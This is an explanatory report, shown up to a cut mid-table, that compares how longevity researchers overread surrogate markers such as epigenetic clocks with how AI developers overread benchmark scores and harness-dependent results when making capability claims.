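# What longevity science's credibility problems suggest about evaluating AI capability claims

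## What longevity researchers and AI developers claim

Longevity science, which many of its practitioners call geroscience, studies how bodies age and whether drugs, diets or other treatments can slow the process. AI evaluation tests what artificial intelligence systems can do. The two fields have little else in common, but in both it takes a long time or a lot of money to observe directly what people most want to know, such as whether a treatment will give people more healthy years or whether a system will do a particular job. So people in both fields measure something easier and draw conclusions from it. In longevity science, this has led to many announcements that went beyond the evidence, and some of the sharpest complaints about them come from longevity researchers.

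### Lifespan, healthspan and the long wait

Lifespan is how long a person lives. *Biomarkers of Aging for the Identification and Evaluation of Longevity Interventions* (Moqri, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) defines healthspan as the period before the chronic diseases and disabilities of aging begin. The cardiologist Eric Topol said in an interview that the average American's healthspan ends at about 64 with a major age-related disease, while lifespan runs to 79 or 80 (Lederman and Calabrese, 2026, *Eric Topol, MD, Discusses Longevity, AI, and Evidence-Based Medicine*). Worldwide, the gap between healthspan and lifespan is about 9.6 years, according to an analysis cited in *Healthy life extension* (Barzilai, 2026).

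Geroscientists hope to narrow it by treating aging itself instead of one disease at a time. Age is the main risk factor for most chronic illness, so a treatment that slowed the underlying biology might delay heart disease, cancer and dementia together. Drugs and strict diets can lengthen the lives of laboratory animals, in some cases more than doubling them, as Leslie (2026) reports in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*. The idea remains a hypothesis in people. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025) note in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* that nobody has yet tested it in a rigorous randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

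Why not give a drug to half of a large group and wait to see who lives longer? The trouble is mostly arithmetic. Cummings and Kritchevsky (2022), in *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, list death from any cause among the possible outcomes and warn that it is rare enough to demand a large sample and a long trial. A textbook sample-size formula gives an idea of how large. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by 20 percent, and the investigators want an 80 percent chance of detecting this while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With two groups of equal size, the number of deaths they must wait for is

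4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two error rates, and 0.8 is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. Now assume, as a round figure for people in their sixties, that 1 percent of the untreated group dies each year and 0.8 percent of the treated group. Collecting 630 deaths then takes about 70,000 person-years: 14,000 people for five years, or 3,000 people for 23. (Death rates climb as the volunteers get older, so the smaller trial would finish sooner than that, though probably still after more than a decade.) And all of this only establishes whether fewer people die during the trial. To learn how much longer they live altogether, someone has to follow them to the end of their lives.

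A trial can get results sooner if it counts illnesses as well as deaths. Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), a proposed trial of a common diabetes drug, would have counted heart attacks and related emergencies, heart failure, stroke, most cancers, mild cognitive impairment, dementia, and death. Even so, Kritchevsky and colleagues write, it would have needed 3,000 people for five years to detect a 20 percent reduction. Leslie reports that the trial never started because it didn't get funding.

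That leaves researchers with evidence that is easier to gather. They can study mice, which live only a few years. They can run small human trials. Of 15 trials and analyses using aging markers that Moqri and colleagues list, seven had or expected 50 participants or fewer. They can also measure a marker, which is a feature of the body that changes with age. Candidates include walking speed, wrinkles in photographs, and epigenetic clocks, which are formulas that estimate age or risk of death from chemical marks on DNA. A marker that a trial uses in place of a clinical endpoint (an outcome that matters to the patient in itself, such as death, disability or disease) is called a surrogate endpoint. Kritchevsky and colleagues state that the field has no accepted surrogate for aging. In their survey of experts in trials, geriatrics and drug development, 94 percent agreed that no single marker could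 settle whether a treatment slowed aging.

### How a score becomes a claim about ability

The AI systems in question are built on a model, which is a very large mathematical function. Developers adjust the function's internal numbers, using huge amounts of text and other data, until it produces useful output. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal, such as filling in a form or fixing a program. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems.

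To run a model on a benchmark, engineers have to write software around it, called a harness, that determines what the model receives at each step, which tools it can call and how much of its earlier work stays available. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the same model scored 38.3 percent.

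The effect appeared again with the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Many news reports compared 99.9 percent with the older model's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects TNW's own coverage and that of others, points out that the 7.8 came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a huge increase.

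Developers publish such numbers in a release, a web page that combines scores, demonstrations and descriptions of what the system is good for, often accompanied by a press briefing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned". The company then writes that Astra handles the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy and judgment. Quotations from pleased customers, video clips and long tables of benchmark results follow. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2* takes the same form but is shorter. Directly above the benchmark table, the company writes that the model "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences."

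The tables and footnotes often support a more modest claim than the opening lines. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates a computer to complete office-style tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI files under professional work. OpenAI also discloses that each score is the best the model reached at any effort setting, that the test setup may differ slightly from the product customers use, and that the demonstration clips are edited excerpts. Readers who reach the bottom of the page can correct for all this, but most people see the claim in a headline.

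The largest claim came at the press briefing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closing the briefing with the words in its headline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can learn whatever a person can. Brockman presented its arrival as his personal belief and left users to judge. ARC Prize, whose benchmark Astra had just come close to completing, called the result a major milestone but did not call the model AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the test's games as closed-ended, with fixed rules, unlike the open-ended real world.

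### Two ladders of claims

Claims in both fields can be roughly ranked by how much they assert, from narrow findings to claims about the outcomes people care about.

| Rung | Aging research | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanism: the treatment alters a biological process that may drive aging | Test item: the system solved this problem |
| 2 | Marker: the treatment shifts a measurement that tracks aging | Benchmark: the system solves this share of a fixed set of problems |
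| 3 | Animal lifespan: treated animals live longer | Simulated job: the system completes realistic work in a test environment |
| 4 | Human function: treated people stay mobile, clear-headed or independent for longer | Measured effect in real use: people who use the system get more or better work done |
| 5 | Human lifespan: treated people live longer | |

This sorting is an inference from how people in the two fields argue, not a published scale. The rows do not match one to one, and a higher row is not always stronger than the one below it. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether to rank a mouse study that measures the right outcome above or below a human study that measures only a marker.

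Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, shows how far the evidence for a well-studied treatment can extend. At the level of mechanism, it blocks mTOR, a protein that helps regulate cell growth. It lengthened both typical and maximum lifespan in genetically varied mice, even when treatment began late in life. Barzilai recounts a randomized trial in which a short course of a drug that acts on the same target improved older adults' responses to influenza vaccine. That result lies between marker and function, and Barzilai adds that it has yet to be replicated more broadly. There are no results on human lifespan.

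Astra has a near-perfect benchmark score and middling to good results on simulated jobs. OpenAI's release includes customer testimony but no measurements of Astra's effects in ordinary use, and Axios wrote at the launch that its real-world performance on such advanced tasks remained to be seen. Mathematics is the one field with direct evidence of real-world results, because a new theorem is the finished product of mathematical work. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

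In the rest of this report, overinterpretation means making a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A company overinterprets if it shows that a drug lowers epigenetic age and announces that the drug makes people younger. So does a developer that reports a score on simulated office tasks and announces that the system can take over office work. Either announcement might turn out to be true, but it would still be an overinterpretation because it goes beyond what the company or developer measured.

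### The complaint from inside aging research

*From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026) starts the modern history of longevity claims in 1889, when the 72-year-old physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard injected himself with an extract of animal testicles and reported that his strength had returned. The extract contained roughly a ten-thousandth of an effective dose of testosterone, according to later calculations. In the 1920s and early 1930s, surgeons who promised rejuvenation grafted ape testicular tissue into more than 500 men in France. The men's bodies rejected the tissue, and the benefits the men reported came from suggestion.

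*Bridging expectations and science*, a 2025 research roadmap, cites a 2023 valuation of about $63.6 billion for complementary and alternative medicine aimed at aging, but notes that relatively few interventions have shown clinical benefit in people. *Longevity clinics* (Demaria, 2025) examines the expensive end of this market, where annual memberships often cost between €10,000 and €50,000 and some packages exceed €100,000. Clients may receive scans, genetic sequencing and biological age tests, and sometimes stem-cell infusions or other treatments without robust safety data. Clinics present the age tests as definitive scores, although researchers still dispute their precision and usefulness. Many clinics also register as wellness businesses, which spares them the oversight a hospital would face.

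Demaria, who works at a European institute for the biology of aging, does not want the clinics to close. They follow clients for years and collect data that ordinary trials miss, and they could contribute to the science if they shared protocols and published their results. But Demaria argues that promises of "reversing aging" or of 20 guaranteed extra years will disappoint people, and that the whole field will suffer for it.

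Others in and around the field have made similar complaints, and not only about clinics. In 2026 the journal *Nature Medicine* ran an editorial titled *Anti-aging interventions need less hype and more clinical evidence*. Sanders (2023), in *Biomarker development for translational geroscience*, warned that expectations based on ambition instead of data would lead to disillusionment and weaken public support. Barzilai objects to celebrating healthspan gains in research that uses outcomes "so elastic that they cannot fail". *Building a framework for integrative longevity science*, a 2026 paper, describes a milder problem, in which companies and even peer-reviewed articles present decades-old health measures, such as resting heart rate and muscle strength, as newly discovered longevity biomarkers.

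None of this makes the underlying science worthless. In the same interview, Topol complained of a "fact-free world of promoting longevity" but praised the work biotechnology companies are doing in mice and rats. Altos Labs, a private company, raised $3 billion for research on life extension. In February 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, awarded seven teams contracts worth up to $144 million over five years, with payment depending on research milestones. The teams will look for early markers that predict long-term health, then use them as surrogates in trials lasting one to three years instead of decades. One team, in San Antonio, will test whether rapamycin and two diabetes drugs, including the weight-loss drug semaglutide, slow physical and mental decline in healthy people in their sixties. The program aims to supply the intermediate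 evidence needed to support later claims about human health.

### The argument from analogy

The case for reading AI claims in the light of this history runs as follows.

1. In both fields, the outcome that matters most is slow or expensive to observe.
2. People in both fields therefore rely on stand-ins that they can measure sooner and more cheaply.
3. In both fields, good news brings rewards, such as customers, investment and attention.
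4. In longevity science, these conditions led people to make and believe claims that the evidence did not support.
5. So the same conditions may be misleading people about what AI systems can do.

For aging, the first two premises come directly from the researchers who design trials. For AI, both are inferences from what developers publish, which includes plenty of benchmark scores but much less measurement of what happens once customers use a system. On rewards, Demaria writes that commercial incentives too often overcome scientific rationale in longevity clinics. The parallel for AI rests on the fact that developers sell the systems whose scores they announce. The fourth premise is causal, and the evidence for it is strongest for the clinics and thinner for academic research. The conclusion's step from aging to AI is also an inference, since these longevity researchers were writing about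 their own field. The strength of that inference depends on whether the two fields are alike in the respects that caused the trouble. The conclusion uses "may" because AI's stand-ins could be better than aging's.

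## Aging clocks as stand-ins for longer life

Medicine has relied on stand-in measures for decades, and after some of them failed badly, statisticians worked out the conditions a marker must meet before it can replace the outcome that matters to patients. Epigenetic clocks, among the most studied markers of aging, meet part of that standard. They predict who will die sooner, and their readings shift when people take certain drugs or change their diets. But nobody has yet shown that a treatment that lowers a clock's reading also lengthens life.

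### Correlates, predictors and surrogates

Yellow-stained fingers correlate with lung cancer and predict who is more likely to develop it. But scrubbing the fingers clean doesn't prevent the cancer, because smoking causes both the cancer and the stains. A surrogate endpoint must do more than correlate with an outcome or predict it. Researchers must be able to use a treatment's effect on the surrogate to work out, with reasonable accuracy, its effect on the outcome.

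Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe a marker that predicts risk very well but fails as a surrogate. Some breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery have no tumor left by the time of the operation. In an analysis of 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, those with no tumor left relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But when a new drug cleared the tumor in more patients than the older treatment did, investigators could infer almost nothing about whether it would also keep more patients free of relapse.

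### Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first influential formal test. Let Z be the treatment a person gets, S the marker and T the outcome, for example length of life. The central condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Under Prentice's condition, treated and untreated people with the same marker value have the same survival prospects, as one would expect if the drug's whole effect passed through the marker. (Prentice also required that the treatment affect both the marker and the outcome, and that the outcome depend on the marker.) *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the condition as too rigid because treatments rarely work through one channel alone.

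Trial-level surrogacy is a property of many trials taken together. For each trial, a statistician calculates the treatment's effect on the marker, ΔS, and its effect on the outcome, ΔT. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Var(ΔT | ΔS) ÷ Var(ΔT)

which is the share of the variation in ΔT, from one trial to the next, that ΔS accounts for. (The full version in Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, also uses the marker's level among untreated patients.) If R² is 1, the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. If it is 0, the marker is no help. For the vanishing breast tumors, R² was 0.03. For another breast cancer marker, the time patients stay free of disease after surgery, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 with overall survival, from eight trials of drugs that target a protein called HER2.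 The same calculation would work for an AI test, with changes to a system in place of drugs.

A marker can meet Prentice's condition and still have a low R². Suppose one drug lengthens life entirely through the marker, so its trial satisfies the condition. Two other drugs move the marker just as far, but one also damages the liver and the other damages the heart, so the three drugs have very different effects on survival. The condition applies to a particular treatment in a particular setting, and *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* warns that a marker may satisfy it for one treatment and fail it for others.

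A marker can also have a perfect R² and still fail Prentice's condition. In a hypothetical class of drugs, each unit of improvement in the marker adds one month of life, but every drug also shortens life by three months through a mechanism unrelated to the marker.

| Drug | Improvement in marker | Life gained through marker | Direct harm | Net effect on life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | 2 months | 3 months | 1 month shorter |
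| B | 4 units | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month longer |
| C | 6 units | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months longer |

The net effect is always the improvement in the marker minus three, so R² is exactly 1. But a treated person lives three months less than an untreated person with the same marker value, which violates Prentice's condition.

Drug A is also an example of the surrogate paradox. It improves the marker by two units, and people with better marker values do live longer, yet the people who take it die a month sooner. A company that measured only the marker would announce a success. So a high R² isn't enough to make a marker safe to use. Investigators also need to know how large an effect on the marker has to be before harm becomes unlikely, which here is more than three units. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note that the paradox can occur even with a very strong correlation if the effects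 are small.

A surrogate can also mislead when the drug does no direct harm. Some unmeasured factor may influence both the marker and the outcome, as smoking both stains fingers and causes lung cancer, or the drug may improve the marker in one group of patients and affect survival in another. Doctors may also change treatment in response to the marker, which alters the outcome. A surrogate can also stop working as medicine improves. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 between the time before the disease worsened and overall survival, based on ten trials from a period when patients had few further treatments. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46.

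### When the marker improved and patients died

The best-known real case involves drugs for irregular heartbeat. Many people who have had a heart attack have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these beats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasonably supposed that they would also reduce deaths.

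The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this against placebo. It randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats the drugs had been able to suppress, so by the standard of the marker the treatment worked in everyone. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is 8.3 percent against 3.5 percent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, puts the risk of death from arrhythmia at 3.6 times the placebo rate, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had prescribed them to prevent. (The review also complains that doctors later overextended CAST itself, applying a result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.)

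Surrogates can be useful despite the result of CAST. Lower blood pressure, for example, is a well-validated surrogate for fewer strokes. But the argument for suppressing extra heartbeats rested on a plausible mechanism, a marker that predicted death, and drugs that moved the marker in the right direction, which is about as much as anyone can now say for an epigenetic clock.

### How researchers build a clock

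Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to DNA at particular sites, and the pattern changes with age. A laboratory can measure the share of DNA copies that carry the tag at each of more than 850,000 sites in a blood sample. In its simplest form, a clock is a weighted sum of some of those shares:

clock age = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

where m₁ is the methylated share at the first site, w₁ is the weight for that site, and so on. A computer finds the weights by fitting the formula to people whose ages are already known. Since there are far more sites than people, a great many formulas would fit about equally well, as Johnson, English and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human age reversal*. The usual fitting method therefore penalizes large weights, which drives most of them to zero and leaves a few dozen or a few hundred sites. The researchers then check the formula on people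 they did not use to fit it.

What a clock measures depends on what its makers fitted it to.

| Clock | What the makers fitted it to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath, Hannum | Calendar age | 353 sites for many tissues (Horvath); 71 sites for blood (Hannum) |
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, estimated from age and nine blood chemistry markers | 9,926 people, with deaths recorded for 23 years |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, estimated from eight blood proteins, smoking, age and sex | More than 2,300 people |
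| DunedinPACE | Speed of decline in 19 bodily measures | 817 people of the same age, examined four times between ages 26 and 45 |

The early clocks estimate calendar age, but a clock that did this perfectly would give the same answer for a marathon runner and a dying patient born on the same day. *Do we actually need aging clocks?* notes that such a clock would help forensic scientists but be irrelevant to health. PhenoAge and GrimAge avoid this problem because their developers designed them to predict mortality instead. DunedinPACE reports the rate of aging. A reading of 1 means one year of biological aging per calendar year, and 0.97 means aging 3 percent more slowly.

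Training a clock to predict mortality makes it better at estimating risk but doesn't make it a surrogate for longer life, because the training data didn't come from trials of anti-aging treatments. The formula captures how people who live longer differ from people who die sooner, and a treatment could change those differences without changing what causes the deaths. *Beyond the hallmarks of aging* (2025) compares clocks to estimating age from photographs of faces, which can work well but explains little about why people age. It also cites a genetic analysis in which the sites used by traditional clocks were no more likely than others to play a causal role in aging.

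### The trial that reported reversing age

The most famous claim based on clocks comes from the TRIIM trial, which ran from 2015 to 2017. *Reversal of epigenetic aging and immunosenescent trends in humans* (Fahy, Brooke and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial's attempt to regrow the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone that produces immune cells and turns largely to fat with age. Ten men joined and one left after about a month. The other nine, aged 51 to 65 at enrollment, injected themselves with growth hormone three or four times a week for a year. They also took the hormone DHEA and the diabetes drug metformin, because growth hormone can raise insulin.

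After a year, the men's ages on four clocks had all fallen relative to their calendar ages, by between 2.2 years (GrimAge) and 3.7 years (PhenoAge). The paper's summary gives the result as a change of −2.5 years "compared to no treatment", but there was no untreated group. The comparison relies on the assumption that without treatment each man's clock would have advanced by exactly one year.

Two details make that assumption more worrying. More than half of the average drop occurred between the ninth and twelfth months. Fahy and colleagues interpret this as age reversal speeding up, but it could also come from a problem with the last set of blood samples. Only a comparison with untreated men whose blood went through the same laboratory could have shown which explanation was right. The clocks also gave very different readings before treatment, when the men were on average 17.5 years younger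 than their calendar age by PhenoAge and less than three years younger by GrimAge. A constant error of this sort would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but the disagreement shows that a single clock age means little on its own.

In the trial's favor, scans showed that other tissue had replaced fat in the thymus in seven of the nine men, and the fall in the Horvath clock persisted after adjustment for changes in the mix of blood cells. The GrimAge reading was still about two years lower six months after treatment ended, although only the first group of volunteers came back for that test. Fahy and colleagues wrote that a larger study had to confirm the results, but they also called the trial the first report of an increase in predicted human lifespan from an available treatment. The prediction came from a formula that nobody had tested as a guide to what treatments do. Four authors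 held shares or options in the company behind the treatment. One was Steve Horvath, who calculated the clock ages and had invented one of the clocks.

The choice of growth hormone makes the result especially hard to interpret, because mice with a lifelong lack of growth hormone signaling live unusually long. According to Johnson and colleagues, these mice also have lower epigenetic ages. Yet the men's epigenetic ages fell after they injected extra growth hormone. If a lower epigenetic age goes with a longer life in the men, as it does in these mice, then both removing the hormone's effects and adding to them must lengthen life.

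That isn't strictly impossible. Fahy and colleagues acknowledge that most gerontologists would rather lower growth hormone than raise it. They reply that the mice carry mutations that alter their development from the start, which may have no bearing on a normal adult. They add that earlier research tended to confuse the effects of growth hormone with those of insulin, which TRIIM tried to control, and that their treatment lasted a year rather than a lifetime. They may be right, but the clocks can't settle this biological question, since they gave the same result in both cases.

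A drop in an aging clock may reflect a single shift rather than slower aging. According to *Beyond the hallmarks of aging*, long-lived mice without working growth hormone signaling differed from normal mice in many traits by about the same amount when young as when old. For those traits, the mice had started from a different baseline and weren't changing more slowly. If a treatment lowers a clock by two years in a single shift, the clock will then advance at its usual speed, and the benefit, if there is one, will stay at two years. A treatment that slowed aging by 10 percent would need 20 years to produce the same gap, but the gap would keep growing. A one-year trial cannot distinguish a single shift from slower aging.

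### Several answers from one diet trial

The CALERIE trial provides much better evidence, because it had a control group. Investigators randomly assigned 220 healthy, non-obese adults, with an average age of 38, either to cut their calories by 25 percent for two years or to eat as usual. The diet group cut their calories by about 12 percent on average. *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports methylation measurements made years later on stored blood from 197 of the participants.

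DunedinPACE fell in the diet group relative to the controls, by an amount equal to aging 2 to 3 percent more slowly. PhenoAge and GrimAge rose equally in both groups. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* reports that, in the same trial, a biological age based on ordinary clinical tests advanced by 0.11 years per year in the diet group and 0.71 among the controls. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans* reports that the diet shifted the methylation sites that track calendar age towards older age. A research team that chose its measure after seeing the results could therefore have reported that two years of eating less slowed aging a lot, slowed it slightly, had no effect or made part of the methylation pattern look older.

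Waziry and colleagues suggest that dieting lowered DunedinPACE but not PhenoAge or GrimAge because the clocks measure different things. PhenoAge and GrimAge estimate the damage a person has built up over a lifetime, which two years of dieting may barely change, while DunedinPACE estimates how fast damage is building up now. This explanation is plausible, and people who cut more calories did show larger drops in DunedinPACE. However, the 19 measures behind DunedinPACE include body mass index, waist-to-hip ratio, cholesterol and blood pressure, all of which improve when people lose weight, so the drop may partly reflect weight loss.

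Waziry and colleagues then go from marker to outcome by citing earlier observational studies, in which a DunedinPACE reading 2 to 3 percent lower went with a risk of death as much as 10 to 15 percent lower. They liken this to the effect of quitting smoking. Applying this to the dieters treats a difference between people as the effect of a treatment, the same inference that failed for breast tumors and extra heartbeats. Waziry and colleagues say that only longer follow-up can show whether the dieters will be healthier or live longer.

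Another diet trial is a reason for caution about that step. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Epigenetic Age Acceleration and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers in Response to Weight‐Loss Dietary Interventions*, studied 144 adults with obesity. At the start, people with faster DunedinPACE readings had worse insulin, cholesterol and inflammation results. Over the following year, though, changes in the three clocks measured were not associated with changes in those health markers. The trial was small and average DunedinPACE barely changed (from 1.00 to 0.99), so an association would have been hard to detect. Still, a clock that tracks differences in health between people may not track changes in the same people's health over time.

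### Fifty-one studies and sixteen clocks

Until recently, each research team chose its own clocks, which made treatments hard to compare. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) gathered 51 studies of drugs, diets, supplements and medical procedures into a database called TranslAGE and calculated the same 16 clocks for each.

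Across all treatments and clocks, the average reading fell by 0.06 standard deviations. It rose by 0.14 in nine studies of events thought to speed up aging and did not change significantly in four control datasets. Nineteen treatments lowered readings overall, five raised them, and about half had no clear effect. The newer clocks responded most consistently. DunedinPACE fell significantly with 16 treatments and rose with one, while the early clocks based on calendar age rose or fell with no obvious pattern. Drugs had larger effects than diet and exercise, and neither supplements nor medical procedures lowered readings significantly as a group.

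Results for some treatments were also consistent across studies. Drugs that block TNF, a protein that drives inflammation, lowered nearly all the newer clocks in patients with arthritis and in patients with bowel disease. Two versions of the Mediterranean diet lowered similar sets of clocks. But five studies of senolytics, drugs meant to remove worn-out cells, gave inconsistent results. Some clocks rose while others fell within the same study, and one clock rose in one study and fell in another.

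This is useful evidence that some clocks detect something real, since random noise would not produce such patterns. But a clock that responds to treatment is a good surrogate only if its response also predicts the treatment's effect on death or disease. TranslAGE contains effects on clocks, ΔS, but no matching effects on those outcomes, ΔT, so nobody can calculate R² from it. Sehgal and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether short-term changes in the clocks correspond to long-term changes in health or lifespan, and that no one has established how large a change would have to be to matter to a patient. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 standard deviations is about one year of epigenetic age, so the average response is less than four months.

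For three other reasons, the responses may not reflect slower aging. The main analysis compares people before and after treatment, without comparing them with untreated people. The responses were also much stronger in the ten studies of people with a disease than in the 41 studies of healthy people, who are the main market for longevity treatments. In the studies of healthy people, no single clock's average drop remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. And some clocks directly include signs of inflammation, as the revised GrimAge does with C-reactive protein, a standard blood marker. An anti-inflammatory drug would probably lower such a clock's age estimate whether or not it slowed aging, as the paper acknowledges.

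Sehgal and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely when several clocks agree. That would be convincing if the clocks were independent. But the paper also notes, when justifying a lenient correction for multiple tests, that clocks often share methylation sites and pick up similar signals. Five clocks that agree may amount to little more than one clock counted five times. Agreement between separate studies is better evidence, and it doesn't always hold up. The paper lists metformin among the drugs with strong effects, whereas Johnson and colleagues describe a randomized trial in 192 overweight breast cancer survivors in which six months of metformin changed none of the clocks. (The patients and the length of treatment may explain the difference. TruDiagnostic, a testing company with employees among the TranslAGE authors, also supplied part of the data.)

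### What it would take to validate a clock

Clock researchers have a good case that the newer clocks deserve a proper test. The mortality-trained clocks and DunedinPACE predict death and have moved in response to treatment, and a marker that failed either check could already be ruled out. Newer versions also give nearly the same result when a laboratory measures the same sample twice, which the older ones often did not. In the meantime, Waziry and colleagues suggest using clocks to pick out short treatments worth following for longer. That seems sensible, because a wrong clock would waste a trial there, whereas if a clinic relied on it, people may take a harmful drug for years.

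To validate a surrogate endpoint, the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence from multiple randomized trials that effects on the marker predict effects on the outcome. On December 19, 2025, the agency accepted bone density as a surrogate for broken bones in trials of osteoporosis drugs. The Institute for Progress notes that the effort took more than a decade, starting in 2013, even though trials had routinely measured bone density for years and no one had to collect new data.

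To test whether a clock can stand in for longer life, researchers would need randomized trials that took blood before and after treatment and then followed people long enough to count deaths, serious diseases or disabilities. For each trial, they would calculate the treatment's effect on the clock and on the outcome. The trials should cover different kinds of treatment, including some that failed or did harm, because successful treatments alone could not reveal a case like CAST, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Researchers should report both R², which measures how closely the two effects are related across trials, and the smallest change in the clock at which harm would be unlikely.

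Validating an aging clock as a stand-in for longer life would take many trials. The colorectal cancer analysis covered 22 trials and 16,762 patients, and its R² of 0.46 still had an uncertainty range of 0.24 to 0.68. Each trial also has to be large enough to measure an effect on survival or disease, so validation requires many of the long, expensive trials that the clock is supposed to replace. The cheapest approach is probably to use trials that have already finished. CALERIE's investigators ran their clocks on blood that had been stored for years, and the same could be done with any finished trial that kept its samples and recorded who died, including trials of heart or diabetes drugs that had nothing to do with aging.

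## Benchmark scores as stand-ins for useful ability

A company that updates an AI model wants to know whether people will get more out of the new version. Finding out takes time, so the company first checks whether the benchmark score went up. The score is then a surrogate, like an aging clock's reading, and almost the same medical standard applies. Across many updates, the effect on the score would have to predict the effect on users. Few developers have published a test of this. Most research on benchmark quality addresses the prior question of whether a benchmark measures the ability its makers say it does.

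### What a score can be valid for

Since the 1950s, psychologists have worked on how to tell whether a test measures what it claims to, because they can't observe intelligence or depression directly and have to infer them from tests. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their vocabulary to AI. It distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on the problems in a linear algebra textbook), from a construct, which is an abstract property such as mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure. To establish it, researchers check that scores agree with other measures of the same construct and don't simply track something else, such as memory.

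Three other kinds of validity are easy to confuse with it. For a benchmark made of medical exam questions, they come out like this:

| Kind of validity | General question | For the medical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the relevant range of cases? | Do they include choosing treatments as well as naming diseases? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an outside standard? | Do the higher-scoring models also do better on real patient records? |
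| Predictive (a form of criterion validity) | Do scores forecast a later result? | Do the higher-scoring models go on to make better decisions in a clinic? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended property? | Does medical knowledge produce the scores, or a knack for multiple choice? |

A test can have one kind of validity without another. If accuracy on math olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on college linear algebra, the olympiad problems are useful for that purpose, even if nobody can say what mathematical reasoning is. Conversely, a benchmark could measure medical knowledge accurately but predict little about patient care, which also depends on asking the right questions and noticing what the patient left out.

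Salaudeen and colleagues therefore treat validity as a property of the claim, not the test. Their example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The modest claim is that a system can answer such questions. A larger one is that it can answer specialist science questions in general, without four options to choose from. The largest is that it has a general ability to reason that extends beyond any human specialty. A developer can cite the same score for all three, but each claim needs more supporting evidence than the one before. Developers have tended to make the larger claims, and Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce a release in which Anthropic presented GPQA as a measure of graduate-level reasoning.

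### Exam questions against hospital records

Medicine is a good field for checking benchmarks because hospitals keep records of what happened to real patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60 percent relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam.

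To test it, they took the correct answer to each question, either a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten patients at a large academic hospital whose doctors had written it into their plan. This matched each exam question with ten real cases that required the same knowledge. They ran seven models on both and calculated how often a model got a real case right when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. If the exam perfectly predicted performance on real cases, that figure would be close to 100 percent.

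| Model | Exam questions correct | Real cases correct | Real cases correct, where the exam answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
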